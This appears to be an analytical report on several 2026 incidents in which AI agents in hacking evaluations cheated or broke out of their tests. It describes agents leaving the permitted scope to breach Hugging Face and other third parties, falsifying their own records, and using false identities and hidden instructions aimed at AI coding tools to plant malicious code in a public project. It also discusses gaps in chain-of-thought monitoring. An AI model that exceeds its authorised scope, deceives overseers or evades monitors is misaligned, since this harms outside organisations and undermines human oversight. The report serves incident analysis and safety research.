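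Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the cases in which a model recognised that an action broke the rules and took it anyway. It also doesn't explain the run involving the outside service well. AISI does not quote the rules of that task, but a model would have to read them very unusually to conclude that it was allowed to attack the evaluator's own systems from the open internet.

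The dreadnode study can help test the two explanations because it varied the rules and kept the tasks the same. If models cheat only because they don't know what is forbidden, telling them should stop them. Kouremetis and colleagues found that models cheated or tried to in 33.0% of runs without a rule and in 8.5% under the strictest prompt. The large fall suggests that many of the models would follow a rule once they had one. Some of the fall may have been due to deterrence, though, because the strictest prompt also warned that the evaluation was monitored, and models that stopped for that reason were not necessarily confused about the rules.

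The 8.5% that remained is close to the rates AISI found for the Claude models, on tasks that also had stated rules. The studies used different tasks and monitors, so the match may be a coincidence, but both found substantial cheating despite the rules. In the dreadnode study, four models cheated more with an anti-cheating prompt than without one. With so few attempts this may be chance, but it would be unexpected if clearer rules were a complete solution.

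Evasion can also mean concealing the cheating, for which AISI has weaker evidence. A model that leaves an action out of its account may be hiding it, or may not regard it as suspicious. The best evidence would be a model that wrote in its reasoning that a step was forbidden, took it, and later told AISI that the step had been allowed, because misunderstanding would not explain that answer well. AISI reports the reasoning and the self-reports separately, and gives no count of such contradictions. The Next Web points to a clearer case from OpenAI, which reported that a model in internal use had got past a security check and published results where OpenAI had forbidden it to. That case arose in a different situation from AISI's tests and does not show what the five models intended.

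AISI's figures probably include both misunderstandings and knowing violations, in unknown proportions. Clearer rules should reduce the misunderstandings. For the knowing violations, AISI says the more fundamental solution would be to train models not to cheat, but warns that this may not be easy, since researchers had reported the same kind of behaviour in leading models more than a year earlier.

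## OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July 2026: what the agents did and how it was found

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack. By comparison, the most serious case in AISI's study, published the same day, was one model's failed attempt to get into the evaluator's systems.

Most of the public evidence comes from documents released on 26 August. OpenAI issued a long technical report, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a shorter account with some of the agents' messages. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the three left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They caught it making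 mistakes, so their counts are estimates. They did not examine OpenAI's security response, so OpenAI is the main source on the warnings it missed.

### ExploitGym and its impossible tasks

In an ExploitGym task, the model receives a program's source code, a description of a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it. That input might only crash the program. The model must turn it into an attack that runs code on the target with privileges the model should not have, because only such code can read the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve the JavaScript engine used in browsers such as Chrome, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

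Some bugs can crash a program but never give an attacker control of it. According to Greenblatt, Wang and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the benchmark's targets are impossible to exploit through the named vulnerability, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks. Their paper on the benchmark doesn't include this estimate.

OpenAI has a firmer but different figure. Before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks (22%). Some of these may be solvable but very hard, and some impossible tasks may be missing from the 198 because a model can capture a flag through a different flaw in the same target.

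Wang and colleagues do not count such captures as successes, and the AI judges they use to identify them seem reliable. Experts checked 58 runs, and one of the two judges agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that Jingxuan He, one of the benchmark's creators, told Bloomberg the team had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built in a way to detect them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, so a correct flag was enough to pass, however the agent got it.

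About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most the models could do.

OpenAI also gave some agents enough budget to work for several days. Wang and colleagues had limited each task to two hours in their main tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped well before the limit because they judged the vulnerability unusable. That is the right conclusion when a task is impossible, but OpenAI found that its own agents rarely gave up.

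### The warnings from May to July

The agents had no direct internet access. They got their software from an internal package server, which ran JFrog's Artifactory and could fetch packages from outside. Many agents shared this server, and it did not keep their activity separate.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes began leaving their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them make the server send requests to outside addresses, and they were sharing what they knew on the message board.

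Agents in unrelated research also reached Hugging Face that day by another route. They found login tokens that users had exposed publicly and used them to set up a relay on the company's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this with the July attack. Even so, OpenAI's agents had been using other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission for weeks before anyone at OpenAI connected the agents with a break-in there.

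OpenAI had three chances to recognise the problem before it restarted the tests in July.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action at the time |
| 27 June | An alert showed a port sweep, a search for machines and services that respond on a network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
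| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the package server. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | They took the server offline, fixed the known flaw and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |

The second warning was the clearest, because the responders had identified the test responsible and found that its agents were using the server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. Agents had also gained administrator access the day before, through a flaw in how the server renewed login credentials, but OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue.

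OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage, and who decided whether to restart the tests, did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. An internal team had seen the board in May, and the responders had identified it in June. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The July repair dealt mainly with the break-in. OpenAI blocked the route to administrator access, removed a login credential that all the agents shared and limited the requests they could make. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board. But the agents still shared a server that could reach the internet.

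The repair also could not undo what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents had the board and a way onto the internet. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model, it found that agents had probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on. The probing had sometimes earned them a reward, which would have reinforced it.

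The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. An agent succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July, only about three hours after the earliest run in Greenblatt's data had started.

### From a request for help to a break-in

An agent with an impossible task started the main message board of the July runs. On the afternoon of 8 July, the agent discovered that it could leave entries on the package server where other agents could see them. After about seven more hours of work, it concluded that the vulnerability in its task could never lead to the flag, because the program threw away the only data the bug affected. It then posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

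Within an hour of that first message, another agent suggested that the flags followed a rule that agents could work out from public information about the benchmark. An agent that had captured a real flag later confirmed this. Giving each target a new flag does little to prevent cheating if a model can calculate the flag.

At this point, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. They did not submit them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a judge would check how they got the flags. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents spent days trying to satisfy or deceive a nonexistent judge. OpenAI says the extra effort did not improve their scores.

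The published check should not be treated as the cause of the attack, and evaluators still have reason to use one. If the agents had known that OpenAI's scorer required only the flag, they might have left Hugging Face alone, but OpenAI would have received false passes that it could not detect automatically. The runs may have produced some false passes anyway. Greenblatt did not closely examine what the agents submitted at the end of their runs, and OpenAI does not say how many passes relied on calculated flags.

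The agents organised much of their work through the board. On 9 July, an agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, took over its notes and became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. Agents worked together on several ways to fool the scorer or falsify the evidence they expected it to check, but by 13 July they had found no method that worked in general. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others.

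The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. According to Greenblatt, the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It took four days and several kinds of weakness:

- On 9 July, agents took control of a test environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet without a login. It was running CyberGym, an older benchmark from the same Berkeley team. The agents used it as a base for later steps.
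- On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens that users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board.
- Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that took advantage of a flaw in the way Hugging Face's servers handled files. One of the servers returned its own configuration, including secret credentials.
- That afternoon, another flaw let agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers. By the early hours of 12 July, they had administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure.

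According to OpenAI, the agents went from running their first command on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By the end, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for other systems, including the company's internal messaging service. They also made a change to a private repository and proposed it for inclusion, but it never became part of Hugging Face's software.

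The agents also affected other companies, to a smaller degree. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that the agents used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, two of which were read-only. OpenAI later reported that one of these accounts had been used to store stolen credentials and attack tools. Modal said the agents had not compromised its own platform.

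He, the ExploitGym author, told Doan and Anderson that models had cheated on the benchmark before, but only inside the sandbox and the code repositories they had been given. In the o1-preview run and AISI's case, the models targeted the evaluators' own systems. In July, agents broke into companies that had no part in the test.

### How many agents took part

Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face itself reconstructed about 17,600 actions over roughly two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

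OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them used the board. The rest would not necessarily have refused to use it, since many may have solved their tasks, run out of budget or never noticed it.

Agents that found the board were very likely to join the attack. Greenblatt identified 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, and more than 90% of them took part. The overall share was lower, at 58% (700 of 1,200), probably in part because some agents had finished before the attack started.

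OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board came from the 198 that its models had never solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as any other task. This is strong evidence that agents used the board because they were stuck. Part of the effect, however, arises because an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to explore the package server. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board.

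The impossible tasks only partly explain what happened, because an agent that cannot solve a task can also stop and report that it is stuck. OpenAI lists four contributing behaviours: cheating to earn a reward, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and taking on other agents' goals. The first two would have been familiar from earlier cases. The last two helped turn many separate attempts to cheat into one attack, since an agent could get a stolen credential or a working exploit from the board instead of finding one itself.

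Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Greenblatt's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Greenblatt suspects that some outside process shut them down but could not identify it. Neither company had yet reported noticing the attack, so the fall in activity may have been luck.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It could tell that an automated hacking system was responsible but not which language model was running it (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Its staff had to investigate with openly available AI models because commercial ones refused to work on the hacking material.

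OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face the next day. It did so as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, some used a publicly known Linux flaw to take control of a machine in its research environment. In a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. The agents went on to control a cluster of machines that supported OpenAI's tests. A security tool detected unusual use of credentials linked to the package server, and OpenAI began to investigate.

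On 20 July, investigators linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored in an outside account. When they told Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face's own investigators had found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

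According to the later timeline, Hugging Face shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's alert, which came from an attack on OpenAI itself. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in while investigating that attack. The timeline does not support the earlier report in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*, based on OpenAI's first statement, that the two companies detected and halted the breach simultaneously.

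The alert came eleven days after an agent first reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and eight days after credentials were first taken from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI might have learned of its involvement even without the alert, since Hugging Face's evidence already included the name of OpenAI's server. But OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that its own systems detected the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

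The scorer, which checked only the flag, played no part in the discovery either.

### Whether monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it had focused them mainly on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research tests like these. It has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluation. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that its current system would have detected the agents' activity early and alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

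The timing is plausible. Hugging Face's servers first leaked credentials at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the monitor would have had to raise an alarm before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been reaching the internet for two days, had filled the board with messages about cheating and had taken over the test environment at Modal. The agents also often wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing.

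The monitor would not have needed to be very accurate. Fifty-three agents had posted on the main board within three hours of the board's first message, more than two days before the breach. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of flagging each agent would have had a 93% chance of flagging at least one. Most of the agents were copies of the same model, so their transcripts probably had much in common, and a monitor that missed one would be more likely to miss the others. That would lower the 93% figure, but having many agents would still have made at least one flag more likely.

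OpenAI gives no test results to support the claim. It does not say whether it ran the current monitor on the July transcripts, how many agents the monitor flagged, or which action would have set off the first alarm. Greenblatt did not check the claim either, because OpenAI's planned safeguards were outside the scope of the inquiry.

The current monitor may also benefit from hindsight. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitoring methods for its review of past training and test runs. If the current monitor includes those improvements, it would naturally do well on the July runs. A fairer test would use a monitor finished before the incident, or try the current one on a different kind of misconduct.

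The false alarm rate is also missing. In a hacking test, almost every transcript contains attempts to break into something. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have about 200 false alarms to review and could easily miss a real one among them.

OpenAI also reports results for other safeguards, but they provide little evidence about how well a chain-of-thought monitor works. In early experiments, models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public products. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the transcripts OpenAI tested. These findings suggest that OpenAI's customers face a lower risk than the July runs might imply.

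OpenAI also says its usual filters would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. Wang and colleagues provide some outside support for this. When they ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on, the filters blocked it before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it made no progress towards an exploit. But the purpose of running ExploitGym was to measure how well a model hacks, and a test with those filters on cannot do that. Evaluators need a safeguard that can stay on while the model attacks its permitted target, and a monitor could be one.

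Under the rules OpenAI had in June, an extra day's warning might have made no difference. On 27 June, its responders received a genuine alert, traced it to the right test and let the run continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

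## OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July 2026: what the agents' reasoning said

A monitor that reads chains of thought can only catch what models write down. During the July runs, the agents wrote down a great deal, and many noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined the attack anyway.

Almost all the public evidence of the agents' reasoning comes from the investigation Greenblatt carried out with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. OpenAI's technical report covers the same events, but the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes it for containing "essentially no verbatim model reasoning".

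### What the investigators could read

During their six days at OpenAI, the investigators had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, which outsiders rarely see.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They checked a sample of messages and found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and most of the others to a likely author. They are therefore unlikely to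 have missed many of the agents involved, although most of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, citing its intellectual property, so Greenblatt paraphrases the rest.

OpenAI could also remove any other non-public information. Greenblatt says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this affected some of their judgements about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

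### What the agents wrote about the rules

The prompt told each agent to attack its target only through the named vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Palisade's chess game, by contrast, had no rule about how to win. Greenblatt does not mention an explicit ban on attacking other companies, but at least some agents recognized that limit anyway. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure.

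The investigators found strong evidence that agents often described their own or other agents' actions as unintended. They saw no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face or otherwise cheating was an intended part of the task.

That second finding is less certain because the search covered only 10 to 30 randomly chosen transcripts. Even if it covered 30 and missed nothing, up to about 10% of the agents could have believed the attack was allowed, at a 95% confidence level. Greenblatt also doesn't say how many agents recognised they were out of scope. Some agents may have misunderstood the rules, as AISI suspects happened in its own tests, but misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the attack as a whole.

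Agents that recognised the limit sometimes gave reasons for ignoring it. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossibility of the task was also a factor in o1-preview's Docker run and AISI's misconfigured task, where the models had no honest way to succeed. The appeal to peers could not have arisen in those cases, because each involved a single model working alone.

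Agents on the board also received requests and assignments from other agents, and Greenblatt suggests they may have treated these as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training in collaboration could explain the behaviour, but testing that idea was outside the scope of the inquiry.

### The agents that held back

Greenblatt describes one agent that worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. A second agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running servers. It decided that using the key that way would be too great an ethical risk, but went on investigating Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials. Greenblatt only paraphrases both agents' reasoning, so readers cannot judge how firm either decision was.

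In another case, an agent found email credentials in the test environment that the agents had taken over at Modal. It considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent accepted.

The agent named on the veto has the same name as the one that had found the exposed Hugging Face login tokens and devised the first malicious dataset. If it was the same agent, it objected to sending a researcher a polite email but not to breaking into a company's servers. The agents applied some limits, but a person responsible for the test would not have found them adequate.

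Such restraint was rare. Agents sometimes asked whether the attack was ethical, but Greenblatt concludes that their concerns seldom changed what they did.

No agent is known to have warned a person. A search of all the transcripts returned ten possible examples of agents considering it. Only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents warned anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. An agent could at least have put a warning in its final answer, but the search found none that did. One agent that found a private key in the logs called for urgent containment, but it sent the message to the board rather than to a person.

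The investigators could not question the research model about its conduct, the way METR had questioned o3, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI says its own researchers could not use the model either. It is therefore unknown whether the model would have admitted the attack if asked.

### The dispute over motive

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, was that its models had inferred that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym solutions and had looked for secret information they could use to cheat. SC Magazine UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* also reported that the agents were trying to get the solutions directly from Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report still listed solutions, along with models and datasets, among the things the agents expected to find there.

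Greenblatt disagrees about the emphasis. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. The model labelled every reason for joining that it found in each agent's reasoning.

| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
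| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. At least 86 of the 100 must have been interested in both the scorer and solutions or other agents' runs, so the two accounts are compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol also picked a main motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60% and solutions or runs for about 30%.

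The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If about 15 of the agents labelled as mainly interested in the scorer belonged in the other group, the lead would disappear. The groups are also hard to separate, because an agent might want to see another agent's run to learn how the scorer had treated it. Some agents in the "solutions or runs" group may therefore not have wanted a solution, so the table probably understates interest in the scorer.

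What the agents already knew also supports Greenblatt's account. They had a way to work out their flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. They thought they still needed a way past the judge, and details of the scorer might have helped with that.

OpenAI's description may fit some of the agents that started the attack better than it fits the hundreds that followed. The search for Hugging Face credentials began after the agent that founded the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that it might be able to retrieve earlier agents' hidden logs for its exact task. Both agents wanted records of other runs, though not necessarily a finished solution. The sample of 100 is not much help here because those agents joined after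 the malicious dataset had worked.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Some thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer, or that they could reach their targets through its network. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier cheating research told others to look for such a connection, though it acknowledged there probably wasn't one. It seemed to lose interest when they found nothing. In much of their reasoning, the agents only hoped to find something useful, so saying that they attacked in order to study the scorer makes the attack sound more planned than it was.

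Only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining, but this motive was common elsewhere in the transcripts. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. One agent had most of its budget left when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It first objected that this would give up its own chance of success, then agreed because it thought that chance was already close to zero. An agent that reasons this way can keep helping a group cheat after it stops expecting to benefit.

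### Open reasoning and an altered record

Although the agents were open in their reasoning, Greenblatt found that at least 20% of them showed clear interest in altering the record of what they had done. Greenblatt also found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. As far as the investigators could see, these were all small and obvious tests.

The investigators also searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. This is surprising because the agents believed that a judge would read their transcripts, and a full transcript would include their reasoning. One agent wrote "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?", but the words that follow are too clipped to show what it decided.

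Greenblatt is unsure why the agents left their reasoning alone but offers some guesses. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, and the agents may have had this in mind. Reinforcement learning may instead have taught them not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, even if they didn't know about the policy. Or they may have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge about how such scorers work.

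If the agents wrote openly out of a habit learned in training, that habit might last as long as OpenAI keeps to its policy. But if they did so because they thought nobody was checking, later models may write less openly once they learn that someone is. OpenAI has since said publicly that it examines agents' chains of thought much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and future models may learn this from their training data or from a web search.

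Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, agents had in some cases tried to conceal their behaviour. Greenblatt found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about avoiding detection by people. In one of the clearest examples of hiding conduct from people, an agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a harmless diagnostic. OpenAI's researchers were running their own search for severe deception and told the investigators that they had found nothing notable so far.

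This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the agents would have been honest with a person. They expected a program to judge them, and few had reason to think a person was watching. In the one example involving Hugging Face's code, where staff might have read the proposal, the agent wrote a misleading description.

### Whether the records are complete and genuine

The investigators relied on the same transcripts that contained the falsified entries to establish what the agents had done, so an agent that had altered its record thoroughly enough might have left nothing to find. Greenblatt considers this unlikely because the tests were far from that level, and the investigators would have expected to see some intermediate cases. They looked for these and found none. The falsified entries were in the record of actions, and nobody has reported altered reasoning.

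The message board has a different weakness. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access to the server that held its messages, and they could have deleted or changed some before OpenAI copied them the next day. Greenblatt thinks a significant change is unlikely, because agents had little reason to make one and the attempts visible in the transcripts all failed. But the investigators had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not check what agents did that day, when changing the messages would have been easiest.

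### An analysis by one of the models involved

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for the investigators. It searched the transcripts, labelled behaviour and picked out passages for people to read. Its reports came to more than a thousand pages, too many for the investigators to check in full.

It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It left out a large amount of data in one early draft, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its first search for deception missed the falsified entries altogether, and a later search designed to find them still missed at least one known case, so the true share of transcripts with falsified entries is probably above 7%. The 20% figure depends heavily on the definition. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other forms of tampering with the scorer.

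GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its write-up of the misleading proposal to Hugging Face did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators had another copy review the case, it replied that the first write-up might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the proposal. An agent could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any part of the attack.

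Greenblatt cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, although the investigators noticed no specific case. The model had cooperated with other agents on activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect them. A deliberate omission could look the same as a sympathetic reading or a mistake. Investigators could check for either kind of bias by having another developer's model, or a team of people, read a random sample of the same transcripts.

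These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators read the quoted passages themselves, and those passages establish that some agents knew they were out of scope and carried on. The counts are rougher, since they depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol applied each label. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker still, because it relies on the model to recognise deception, and the model had already failed to describe a clear case properly. The finding that no agents warned people is more believable, because a model biased in the agents' favour would likely have reported any attempt to raise the alarm.

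## Cyber tests left open to the live internet, 2026

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a package server before they could reach Hugging Face. In two other sets of hacking tests, which became public within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. AISI gave its models access on purpose. In tests built by Irregular, a security company that works for several AI developers, a misconfiguration left internet access open, although the models' prompts incorrectly stated that there was none.

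Some of the models then attacked people and companies that had no part in the tests. A model is cheating if it attacks a system it knows is outside its task, but it may be following a faulty set-up if its instructions imply that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, even if the damage is the same.

### AISI's runs of 25 to 28 July

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not.

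AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. It did not tell the agents to use the connection only for tools, or to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it was not clear at the time that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI reports no such actions in the 44 runs by the other five models.

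These rates are a poor guide to how often each model would do this on its own, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents did. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public view, and used it to look for a way into the range. It registered accounts with outside companies. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet, with attack code on it for software in the range. OpenAI says this did not work and that there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

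### False identities and a real maintainer

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical paper on the run. The agent searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found a project that it seems to have mistaken for one connected to the task. It then submitted a pull request containing the malicious code.

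The project's two maintainers had to approve the change. The agent researched them and invented several identities to pressure them. It emailed both under false names and used a second GitHub account to endorse its own code. It also hid instructions for any AI coding tools that might read the project's pages, and left a fake notice for the next AI agent that the change had been approved.

Someone warned publicly that the code was malware. The agent denied it, the second account backed the denial, and the first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". AISI says the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A human maintainer refused to approve the change.

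AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world, but some incidents came close to causing some. In one, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and Willison's extract shows that the agent briefly had access to that environment. Had they run it on an ordinary computer, the agent could have gained access to their files.

AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity because the agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI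 accepts that a monitor built to watch the evaluation itself could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

### What the Mythos 5 agent understood

According to the technical paper's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own reply so that it would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent therefore intended to mislead readers. This is stronger evidence of deception than anything in AISI's earlier study of five models, where a false self-report could have been a misunderstanding.

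The passage does not show whether the agent thought the maintainer was a real person, because the agent could have written the same words to someone it took for a character in the exercise. AISI's technical paper says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, and AISI's summary calls the evidence "a mixed picture".

An error in the prompt may partly explain these actions. In a number of runs, it led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of scope, a situation similar to the impossible tasks in earlier cases. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

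Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open connection and no filters attacked real targets. His criticism of the set-up is fair, and AISI accepts much of it, but the open connection explains only how the agent could reach the maintainer. The agent also had to choose a target outside the networks listed in its prompt and decide to deceive the people responsible for it. On 23 October, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had done this. Its title refers to "alignment failures", so AISI evidently does not blame the configuration alone.

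### Anthropic's search and what it found

After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, Anthropic searched its old hacking tests for runs in which a model might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, none of which had contacted Anthropic. The two that Anthropic had reached by the time of publication had not noticed the intrusions.

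All six were CTF runs in environments that Irregular built. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and did not limit where the model could look for the flag. The models did not need sophisticated techniques, since weak passwords and unprotected services were enough.

The first search missed a case. In August, while preparing material for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found more transcripts with internet access, according to its longer assessment from September. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another third party's system. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. METR's investigation will be a useful check because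 a Claude model did the reviewing.

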